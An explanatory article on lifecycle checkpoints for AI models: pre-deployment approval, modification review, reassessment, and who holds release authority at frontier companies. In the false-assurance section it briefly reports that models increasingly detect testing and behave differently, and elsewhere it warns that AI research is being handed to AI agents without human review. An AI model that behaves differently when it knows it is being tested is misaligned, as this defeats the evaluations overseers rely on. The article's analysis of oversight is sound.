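# Lifecycle checkpoints for AI systems: pre-deployment approval, material modification review and periodic reassessment

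## What a lifecycle checkpoint is

A lifecycle checkpoint is a formal point in the life of an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which a named person or body reviews evidence and decides whether people may use the model, change it or keep it in use. Three checkpoints cover most of that life. Pre-deployment approval comes before a use begins, when the reviewer decides whether to allow the model in that use. Material modification review follows a change to the model, its use or its safeguards (the filters, access limits and monitoring that lower its risk) if the change could invalidate the reasons for the last approval. The reviewer then decides whether that approval still covers the changed model. Periodic reassessment is due at a fixed interval even if nobody has changed anything, because users find new uses, attackers learn new techniques and testers build better tests. At this checkpoint,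 the reviewer decides whether the reasons for approval still hold.

### The stages of a model's life

A model's life begins with training. The developer gathers data, runs a learning algorithm over them on a large set of processors, and then trains the model further to follow instructions and decline some requests. The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model for coding, research or testing, often before any outsider can. Some models never go beyond this stage. To release a model publicly, the developer may keep it on its own machines and sell access, open it to selected customers first, or publish the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy published weights, and nobody can recall them. After release, the developer updates the model and eventually retires it, moving its users to another.

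*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the lifecycle more finely, into 32 stages from data sourcing to decommissioning. It treats updates as a separate stage from first distribution because they reach users automatically and often without anyone reviewing them. The paper also maps three sets of AI rules onto its stages and finds that the evidence they require is concentrated around deployment, where regulators can see a system, although developers choose the data, alignment strategy and capability limits much earlier. This finding depends on how the researchers classified each provision, and others might classify some differently. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which disclosure duties for internal use are minimal and most obligations start at external release.

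"Deployment" here means any use of a model, inside the company or outside it. If it meant only public release, a company could use a powerful model throughout its own research for as long as it liked before reaching the first checkpoint. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a survey of company practice, recommended assessing risks before development as well as before deployment, since even an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals or leaks it.

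A model is also different from the system built on it. The model is the trained artefact that turns an input into an output. The system, which is what people interact with, combines the model with standing instructions, filters, search tools, memory and permission to act. The same model might answer homework questions in one system and send payments in another, so approving the model does not establish that a particular system is fit for use. A system can also change while its model stays the same. For example, the UK government suggested a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins, which can happen without changing the model's weights.

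This distinction corresponds to two roles. The developer trains a model or substantially changes it, and the deployer uses it in a product or an organisation. An AI company that runs its own chatbot is both, while a hospital that buys access to the model is only a deployer. Each role has information the other lacks: the developer has the training history and test results, and the deployer knows who the users are and how a wrong answer would harm them. A model can therefore pass its developer's checkpoint and fail its deployer's. American bank supervisors dealt with the same split when banks bought statistical models from outside firms. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, calls for vendors to supply test results and a clear account of the model's limits,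 and for banks to still validate their own use of the product.

### The five parts of a checkpoint

A checkpoint consists of a trigger, required evidence, a named decider, a set of possible decisions and a record.

The trigger is the event or date that makes the checkpoint due, such as a plan to open the model to the public, a round of retraining, or the end of a twelve-month term. It has to be specific, because a policy that calls for review "where appropriate" lets the team under review decide whether there will be one. The UK government proposed that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a risk threshold has been crossed, and this standard works equally well for triggers.

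The required evidence is the material the decider must see. It is settled before the results come in, because a team that chooses its evidence afterwards can leave out whatever is unwelcome. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the evidence would normally include test results, a description of the safeguards, and an estimate of residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Sometimes the required evidence does not exist. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks in that position to document the gap, inform users and senior management of it, and use other controls to make up for the uncertainty.

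The named decider is either a person identified by office or a body with a known way of reaching decisions. NASA is a clear example. *A Look Under the Hood of NPR 7120.5D* (Blythe, 2013) describes how its rules for space projects define a "key decision point", at which a "Decision Authority" decides whether a project is ready for its next phase. The Associate Administrator holds that authority for the most expensive and highest-priority projects, and may delegate it one level down. The head of the relevant directorate holds it for the others. An independent board reviews the project beforehand, on the principle that "projects don't check their own work". AI companies have often been vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company at 25% for its public account of its governance structure. The company had described a three-step process ("plan; evaluate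 and mitigate; and decide") and promised that senior decision-makers would take part, but gave too little detail about which bodies those were.

The possible decisions are to approve, approve with conditions, refuse, or withdraw an earlier approval. Conditions might cap the number of users, block a feature or set an expiry date. The Federal Reserve and OCC gave banks a similar range of options. If validation found significant deficiencies, a bank was to bar the model or allow it only under tight constraints until it had fixed them, and to reject the model if no fix was possible. A meeting does not count as a checkpoint if the only real choice is whether to launch today or next month.

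The record sets out who decided what, on which evidence and under which conditions. It also identifies the exact version approved, which later reviewers need as a baseline for judging changes. The 2011 bank guidance called for an inventory listing each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and the period for which the model should remain valid. The end of that period sets the date of the next checkpoint. Records of this kind are usually internal. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish a register of decisions covering every release, and that military and intelligence programmes keep one that discloses the existence of each entry even if its contents are secret.

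### Neighbouring practices

Monitoring, incident response, audit and disclosure all address the same risks, but a company can do all four without making a formal decision about a model.

Continuous monitoring produces information, while a checkpoint requires someone to make a decision. ISACA's *Governing AI Across its Lifecycle*, a toolkit from an association of audit and risk professionals, aims to help organisations move from periodic reviews to continuous oversight. But monitoring can run for years without obliging anyone to decide anything. Automatic alarms are harder to classify. Suppose a developer counts attempts to get hacking advice out of its model, and its software tightens a filter whenever the count passes a set level. This is monitoring joined to a safeguard, because nobody reviews anything. If the same alarm obliges the head of safety to decide within a week whether the model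 stays available, it triggers a checkpoint.

Incident response exists to stop harm already under way, so speed matters more than complete evidence. When an engineer on night duty shuts a model down under standing authority, she makes a decision about its use, but it is still incident response because she has to act on what she can see at that moment. Restarting the model calls for a checkpoint, because by then there is time to ask what went wrong and whether the repair works. A company that leaves the restart to the same engineer, with no required evidence and no record, has skipped that checkpoint.

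An auditor checks whether the checkpoints took place and whether they worked. The Federal Reserve and OCC separated this role from control. Risk-control staff could restrict a model, while internal auditors checked that validations happened on time. Auditors who had done validation work themselves were not to assess the overall framework. An outside evaluator hired before a release supplies evidence if the company remains free to proceed whatever the findings, but is a decider, whatever title the contract uses, if the company has bound itself not to release without the evaluator's consent.

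Disclosure informs people outside the decision. The form of disclosure closest to a checkpoint is the model report in which a company explains why it went ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to European Commission rules that require companies to give their reasons for deployment in such reports. A company could write down those reasons while making the decision, or write them later to justify a launch date the sales department had already set, and the two reports might read much alike. The report can serve as the record of a checkpoint if it shows who decided and what information they had at the time. Sending it to a government agency adds a second checkpoint only if the agency has the power to refuse deployment.

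### Where the idea comes from

The checkpoint takes much of its form from product development. The management scholar Robert Cooper set out the stage-gate method in *Stage-gate systems* (1990). In *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (1994), he described it as the successor to a 1960s process based on NASA's. A project passes through stages of work, with a gate before each. According to Stage-Gate, the company that sells the method, the team brings a set of deliverables to the gate, and business leaders assess the project against fixed criteria and choose between go, kill, hold and recycle. They also set the date of the next gate.

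Some of this transfers poorly to AI. The criteria are commercial, such as market attractiveness and financial reward, and the main thing at risk is the firm's own money. *Winning at new products* (Cooper, 2006) could therefore recommend starting some launch work before the gate has approved it, because if the project is cancelled, the firm has wasted some money on training and brochures. Early use of an unapproved AI model can put other people at risk. The method is also weak after launch. It includes a post-launch review, but Cooper reported that 78% of businesses did not carry out a proper one.

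The later checkpoints came from bank supervisors. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, covered the quantitative models that banks use to grant credit, value assets and estimate losses. It included all three checkpoints in recognisable form: banks were to validate a model before its first use, validate material changes, and review every model at least once a year. Full validation at some fixed interval was also considered good practice. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who have the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed.

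The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, in a joint move with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is looser on nearly every point relevant here. Validation "generally" comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using the model first, with extra attention to its limits. The annual review is gone, and the timing of validation now varies with the model. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use such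 systems.

The best-developed precedent for periodic reassessment therefore no longer sets a fixed interval. The agencies attributed the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They gave no figures on how many faulty models the annual reviews had caught, so the value of a fixed interval remains an open question.

In AI policy, an early version of the decision appears in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Once an organisation has studied a system's context and likely effects, it should know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy it. After measuring the risks, the organisation decides again whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST assigns responsibility for risk decisions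 to executive leadership and calls for regular testing in operation. But organisations may choose which parts to use and apply them in almost any order, so they can follow the framework without specifying what triggers a decision or who makes it for a given model. NIST is revising the framework.

### The main laws and policies

Four sets of rules give the checkpoints most of their present content for frontier models:

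- The EU AI Act (2024) is the European Union's general law on AI, with duties that depend on how risky a system's use is and separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) is a voluntary code that those developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act.
- SB 53 (2025) is a California law under which large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state.
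- Company safety frameworks are developers' own published policies on how they assess severe risks, which capability thresholds (levels of ability set in advance) call for stronger safeguards, and how they decide whether to proceed.

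## Why formal decision points may improve accountability

The main argument for lifecycle checkpoints is that they make AI developers more accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability in a way that let him check whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is narrower than the word's frequent use to mean little more than good behaviour. The actor, which may be a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a manager, a court, an auditor or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. According to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, scholars usually break the concept down into these same steps.

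Transparency alone does not meet this definition. A developer can publish 200 pages about a new model when no particular body has the job of examining them. A voluntary briefing may also fall short, because the developer could decline to give it. Bovens counts bad publicity and a veto by the forum as consequences, along with fines and dismissals. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can usually only expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

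Pre-deployment checkpoints fit awkwardly with the retrospective part of Bovens's definition, under which actors answer for what they have already done. He classes the power to direct conduct in advance as control, which is broader than accountability. But a checkpoint can support accountability both before and after release. Before release, the team that built the model explains its work to the decider, who can question the team and refuse approval. After release, the company may have to explain the decision to a regulator, a court or the press, and the checkpoint record gives them something to examine. Accountability within the company can work well even if accountability to outsiders is missing, for example because the company never shows anyone the record. Bovens also points out that people who expect to answer for a decision often adjust it beforehand, so the prospect of later questions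 might make the decision more careful.

### The argument for checkpoints

The argument has four premises:

- A checkpoint identifies who decided, so the forum knows whom to question.
- It fixes the criteria and the evidence before anyone knows the result, so the forum has a standard to apply that the developer did not choose to fit the outcome.
- It makes "not yet" the default. Without a checkpoint, a launch tends to go ahead unless someone stops it, and the person with doubts has to make the case. With a checkpoint, the model stays unreleased until the decider approves it, so the people who want to release it have to make the case.
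- Its record lets others judge the decision later by what the decider knew at the time.

If these premises hold, a forum can ask its questions and expect answers. The consequences still have to come from elsewhere, such as a law, a contract or a board of directors. The conclusion also applies only to accountability. A company could make a bad decision at a well-run checkpoint and be fully accountable for it, so the claim that checkpoints lead to better decisions needs its own evidence.

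### Two developers after the same harm

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each train a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. They run the same tests. Without a filter, each model breaks into three of ten practice networks, and with a filter it breaks into none. Outside testers spend four days trying to get around each filter, and fail. Both companies release their models. A month later, criminals get around both filters and use each model to help shut down a hospital's computers.

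Alder has a formal decision point. Its policy, written before the tests, allowed a release only after two weeks of attacks on the filter, unless the head of safety gave written reasons for an exception. She approved the release after four days and wrote that the filter had held so far. At Birch, which has no formal decision point, testers posted their results to a project channel, nobody replied with an objection, and the launch went ahead on the planned date. An investigator then questions both companies.

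| The investigator's question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided to release the model? | The head of safety, on a recorded date | Several managers knew the launch date, and none of them formally approved it |
| What result would have stopped the release? | Any break-in with the filter on, or less than two weeks of attacks without a written exception | Nobody had set one |
| Did the company follow its own rules? | It used the exception, so the question is whether the reasons were good enough | It had no rule for this decision |
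| What did the decider know? | The test results and the ten missing days | The results were in the channel, but it is unclear who read them |
| Did anyone object? | One tester asked for the full two weeks, and the file contains the reply | An engineer remembers raising it in a meeting, and others do not |

Although Alder's decision was no better than Birch's and its model did the same harm, the investigator can judge Alder's decision by asking whether a careful person would have given up ten days of testing for the reason in the file. At Birch, she first has to find out whether anyone made a decision.

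A court might still hold Birch liable as a company without working out which employee did what. An investigator with the power to demand emails could reconstruct much of what happened. So accountability is possible without a checkpoint, but it takes longer and depends more on the investigator's powers and on people's memories.

In this example, the best evidence against Alder is its own file. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its records thin or to let lawyers write them. If checkpoints are voluntary, the company with better records may come out of an investigation worse than its careless rival. A law could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to keep these records and treating a missing record as a breach in itself.

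### Responsibility among many people

Outsiders often cannot tell who in an organisation contributed what to a decision. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens describes how decisions pass through many people, committees follow rules they inherited, and people leave before anyone finds out that their ideas did not work. An AI release is a clear example because it depends on the people who train the model, test it, build its filters, check the law and set the launch date.

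A checkpoint can make this problem worse. If twelve people must sign the approval, each can assume that the other eleven read the evidence. When something goes wrong, the company can name twelve approvers, but none of them will feel that the decision was theirs.

Bovens says a forum can deal with the problem of many hands by holding the whole organisation to account, making the person at the top answer for everyone, picking any member to answer for the group, or judging each person by their own contribution. He considers individual judgement the fairest basis for sanctions and thinks collective blame suits only special cases, such as small bodies whose members decide together. Judging individuals requires knowing what each of them did, and a checkpoint can record this if each person signs for something different. A tester might confirm that the results are accurate and an engineer that a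 filter works as described, while only one person signs to approve the release. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) similarly calls for sign-offs on the system's purpose, developer sign-offs on design changes, and a separate authorisation for release that includes plans for reversing it.

*Who Can Say No?* proposes that the company make a fuller record before it acts. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor outside the company would read the full record. The public would get a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished. Naming the decider is meant to keep committees from obscuring who made a decision, not to make one person take the blame for a failure of the whole institution.

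This answers much of the objection, but naming a decision-maker is only useful if that person had a real choice. If the chief executive has already announced the launch date, a head of safety who signs the form the day before launch has little say in the decision. How companies divide authority therefore matters as much as whose name is on the form. The people involved may also be handing their work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that companies are delegating more and more of their AI research to AI agents, a process that would end with no human reviewing or authorising that research.

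### Mechanical approval

A reviewer who has seen fifty good submissions in a row may approve the next one without reading it. The checkpoint then produces a complete record of a decision that nobody thought about. There is evidence on this from surgery, where many hospitals adopted the same kind of formal pause and researchers could measure patient outcomes.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The checklist requires the operating team to stop three times: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. At the second stop, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the procedure, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient is likely to lose. None of the hospitals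 had held formal team briefings before. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied afterwards, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

This was a before-and-after study, not a randomised trial, so something other than the checklist may have caused part of the improvement. Staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them, although the improvement remained significant after adjusting for whether an observer was in the operating room. The researchers also tracked six basic safety steps, such as counting the sponges and giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after it, so the checklist changed what teams did, but they still missed at least one step for 43.3% of patients.

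Ontario, Canada, then provided a much larger test. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in at least 98% of operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Despite the high reported use, complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, and the fall in the adjusted death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% could be due to chance.

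One explanation is that many teams completed the form without really doing the checks. Ontario did not require team training before public reporting began, and hospitals reported their own compliance. The Hospitalist covered an accompanying editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, but this does not prove that completing it saved them, since staff may have skipped steps when a patient was already in trouble. Urbach and colleagues also allow that the checklist may work less well than the early studies suggested. Critics writing for Longwoods, some of whom had helped introduce the checklist, dispute the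 Ontario study's methods and conclusions.

The two studies disagree less about deaths than their headline figures suggest. In the WHO study (Haynes et al.), the death rate at the four hospitals in high-income countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. In Ontario, the odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the earlier odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a halving of deaths. The disagreement over complications is harder to explain. They fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at those four hospitals, but hardly fell in Ontario. The Ontario study relied on administrative records, which may have hidden some of the change.

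The size of these effects cannot be used to predict how much checkpoints would help with AI. A surgical checklist mostly confirms steps that everyone agrees are right, in work that hospitals do every day. Decisions to release a frontier model are rare, and experts may disagree about the right answer. However, AI checkpoints probably share the risk of measuring only whether a form was completed. A regulator that counts signed approvals might find 100% compliance without learning whether anyone read the evidence.

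Figures on how often reviewers ask for another test, add a condition or refuse approval would be more useful. Even these would be hard to interpret, because teams that know the criteria may submit only models that meet them, so a checkpoint with no refusals could be working perfectly. A company could check more directly by occasionally giving its reviewers a submission with a serious flaw and seeing whether they notice.

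### Deadlines and the cost of delay

When a system cannot launch without approval, the person deciding comes under pressure as the launch date approaches. They may read less of the evidence, or accept a doubtful result that they would have tested again if they had more time. The pressure is likely to be worse when they work for the company that wants to launch. Rules that silence never counts as approval and that the review period starts only when the evidence is complete would help. Neither rule would remove the pressure of a launch date that the company has already given to customers and investors.

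Delaying a release also has drawbacks. People who would have benefited from the model have to wait. If the new model fixes a fault, delay also keeps the faulty version in use, so defaulting to delay no longer favours safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. If enough customers switch, the delay might lead more people to use the less tested model.

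The usual reply is that the length of a review should depend on the risk, with a short route for urgent repairs and a long one for models with dangerous new abilities. This makes sense, but someone has to decide which route a model takes, and the launch team will prefer the short one. Competition is harder for a single company to deal with. A rule that covers all the main developers would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, though it might not cover developers in other countries.

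### False assurance

Approval can make a model seem safer than the evidence shows. Customers may take it as a guarantee, and staff may stop looking for problems. This is especially dangerous with AI because the tests are weak. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Test conditions also differ from real use. The risk may still be high even if red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, find nothing, especially if they had little time or access.

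Criteria fixed in advance can cover only the dangers a developer has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A model could therefore pass every test and still cause harm in a way the tests did not cover. A developer can also usually rewrite its own policy, so the criteria hold only while it remains committed to them. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

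Reviewers can limit false assurance by recording what a checkpoint did not establish. They might note that an approval covers use by vetted customers for six months, that testers had no access to the model's internal workings, and that nobody tested the model in languages other than English. Decision-makers can also treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a capability threshold, or were close to one, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This shows that companies can act on incomplete evidence when they have decided beforehand how to respond to it, though it does not show whether the safeguards were strong enough.

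Without a checkpoint, the same weak tests would still inform the decision to release, and nobody would have to write down their limits. So false assurance is mainly a reason to write approvals narrowly. It becomes a reason against having checkpoints only if approval makes people trust a model enough to drop other protections, as could happen if a hospital skipped its own tests because the developer had already approved the model.

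### Evidence from AI companies

No study appears to directly compare AI developers with and without formal checkpoints. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that AI risk management practices work in the real world, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, most of which are recent, and no standard external audit exists. One study found that AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. As of February 2026, it was too early to judge the effects of the new laws in detail.

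A direct test of checkpoints would be difficult because there are only a few frontier developers, and those that choose strict checkpoints may be more careful in other ways. Severe harms are also rare. Data from more than 200,000 surgical procedures in Ontario were not enough to settle whether a checklist saved a small number of lives, so a handful of AI releases each year could not show whether checkpoints prevent disasters.

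Researchers could test the narrower claim about accountability much sooner. They could give independent investigators the files from past releases, some with a formal decision point and some without, and ask them who made each release decision, by what standard and on what evidence. If the investigators answered no better with the files from releases that had a decision point, the argument would be much weaker.

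## Who has the authority to decide

Every checkpoint needs a named decider, but several other people shape a release decision before and after that person makes it. Their work divides into five roles:

- Preparing the evidence: staff test the model and its safeguards and write up the results.
- Challenging the evidence: people who did not produce it look for mistakes, missing tests and weak reasoning.
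- Recommending: a person or group weighs the evidence and the objections, then proposes a decision with reasons.
- Deciding: someone accepts or refuses the residual risk on the company's behalf.
- Overseeing: a body above the decider learns of the decision and can reverse it.

A company with ten employees cannot give each role to different people, and much larger companies combine them too.

### When roles merge or nobody holds them

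Testers who check their own work tend to repeat their mistakes. If they assumed that attackers would write in English, they will probably assume it again when they review the results. A person who both prepares the evidence and makes the decision doesn't have to convince anyone else. The harm is harder to see when the same person recommends and decides. If that person asks colleagues for their views and then writes a single memo, there may be no record that anyone advised against the launch.

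Leaving a role unfilled causes different problems. The imaginary developer Birch had no decider, and it launched its model because nobody replied to the test results. Without a challenger, the decider sees only what the launch team chose to present. Without an overseer, a bad decision stands until someone outside the company notices it.

In May 2024, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the full board on critical safety decisions, and named four directors to lead it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Altman's own management would have shaped many of those decisions. Fortune (2024) suggested that his place on the committee could draw scrutiny, because Jan Leike, a safety leader who had just resigned, had accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI later made the committee an independent oversight body chaired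 by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, and did not list Altman as a member. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee now belongs to, has since added Paul Christiano, who evaluated frontier models for the US government.

A body can also have formal authority to approve a release while someone else controls the launch. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release when it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had included an early version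 of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

Microsoft could run the test because it had both the model and the users. The board's approval would have mattered more if Microsoft's engineers had been unable to switch the model on without it. A company can enforce such a requirement by setting its release software to block a new model from reaching users until the decider's approval is on file.

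### How four companies divide the roles

The table compares four current documents: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It is based on their published wording and may not match what the companies do in practice.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
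|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report | Staff compile reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Unnamed staff assess capabilities and residual risk | The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the risk assessment |
| Challenging it | Other staff comment on the draft, and usually trusted outsiders do too | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and may ask for outside opinions | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | Research or product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines as needed |
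| Recommending | No separate role | The Safety Advisory Group | No named body | No named body |
| Deciding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined in some cases by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, the Director of Alignment and Risk |
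| Overseeing | The board and the Trust receive the decision, with no stated power to reverse it | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | Unspecified "escalation procedures" | The board oversees compliance, with no stated power over deployment |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, which covers the company's released models together and appears every three to six months. They also decide on any deployment plans that follow from it. Anthropic does not explain what happens if the two disagree, but since both must approve, it seems that either could block a plan.

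The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members, must also approve the report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk because other companies' models already pose so much. There is good reason to make this argument harder to use, because if every developer relied on it, all of them could release models that none would have considered safe on its own. But the policy gives questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the two people whose power the rule limits helps to decide whether the argument plays a "major role".

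OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions do not add anyone to the people who make the decision.

OpenAI separates recommending from deciding more clearly than the other three companies. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. But the chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who often objects could lose the position when the term ends. The same person chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's recommendation, so the group cannot block a decision by withholding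 one.

"The Board" has the power to reverse a decision, but OpenAI now has more than one board. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of deployment governance, and under that framework the chief executive decides. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not explain whether the Irish directors could stop a release in Europe that the chief executive had approved.

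At Meta, the same person could both prepare the evidence on a model and approve it. One passage of Meta's framework allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a deployment. Another makes the Director responsible for the risk assessment and calls for the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the second passage governs, the two roles are separate, although the Chief AI Officer still supervises the Director. Meta also plans to send all reports of non-compliance to both of them and to its internal governance team, so the Director would receive an employee's report that the Director had improperly approved a model. Anthropic's rule is better because it requires at least one recipient to be a board member when a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

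### Criticism of these arrangements

The Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised how several companies assign authority. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies for it. The index recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It said it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. It also noted that Meta had not specified any board power over deployment decisions and that xAI had no defined decision-maker. Four other companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had not published a framework.

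Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have replied publicly to these points, but Google has partly answered them elsewhere. In an update on its responsibility work, Google (2026) states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". A separate council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The index's description of Google DeepMind as having no identified decision-maker is therefore too strong, since the forum is a named body that approves releases. The harder part of the criticism remains, because the forum might still be unable to refuse a release that the chief executive wanted.

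Google DeepMind could settle much of this by naming the forum in its framework. The three-sentence governance section says responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" but lists none of them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin". According to the Future of Life Institute, version 2.0 had named councils that might review the company's response plans, so the framework has become less specific. A company that prefers general wording because committees change their names and members could name an office instead, as NASA does.

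The index judged published documents and acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Google DeepMind may have a clear chain of authority that every employee knows, but after a bad release, outsiders still could not tell whether the right person had made the decision.

New laws may not force companies to be more precise. State laws in California, New York and Illinois, as quoted in the index, require a framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments as part of a deployment decision, and which governance practices ensure that it follows the framework. A company could describe this process in some detail without identifying who makes the final decision. The EU's Code of Practice goes further, calling for companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process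 works. Oversight must go to a committee of the management body or to a suitable independent body.

### When the adviser says no and the chief executive says yes

Suppose the advisers find that a determined attacker can get around a new model's safeguards within a day. They ask for four more weeks of work. The chief executive has promised customers they will have the model on Thursday and wants to go ahead.

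At OpenAI, the chief executive could release the model. The company would have a record of the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and employees could request a summary of its recommendation. The board could reverse the decision, but OpenAI does not specifically require its leadership to tell the board committee about the disagreement before Thursday. If the committee found out a week later, the board could still withdraw a model running on OpenAI's own machines, but it could not recall published weights.

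Anthropic's policy appears to prevent the chief executive from approving the report alone if the Responsible Scaling Officer refuses. If internal experts objected instead, the chief executive and the officer could overrule them together. They would have to share the experts' feedback with the board and the Trust "promptly", but only after making the decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer could overrule the Director of Alignment and Risk. Google DeepMind's framework does not give enough detail to determine who could overrule an objection.

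Three arguments support letting a chief executive overrule the advisers. The advisers look at a few categories of severe harm, while the chief executive must also weigh the benefits of the release and the harm from delaying it, for instance if the new model fixes a security flaw. Advisers may also be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a late product. And if the advisers had the final say, the chief executive could more easily avoid blame for the result.

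The case against letting the chief executive decide is that they usually have the most to gain from the launch and face the most pressure from investors and customers. This is why the index recommends ending the override at OpenAI. But a veto for the Safety Advisory Group would achieve little while the company's leadership still chose its members every year, because a chief executive who expected a refusal could appoint more agreeable people.

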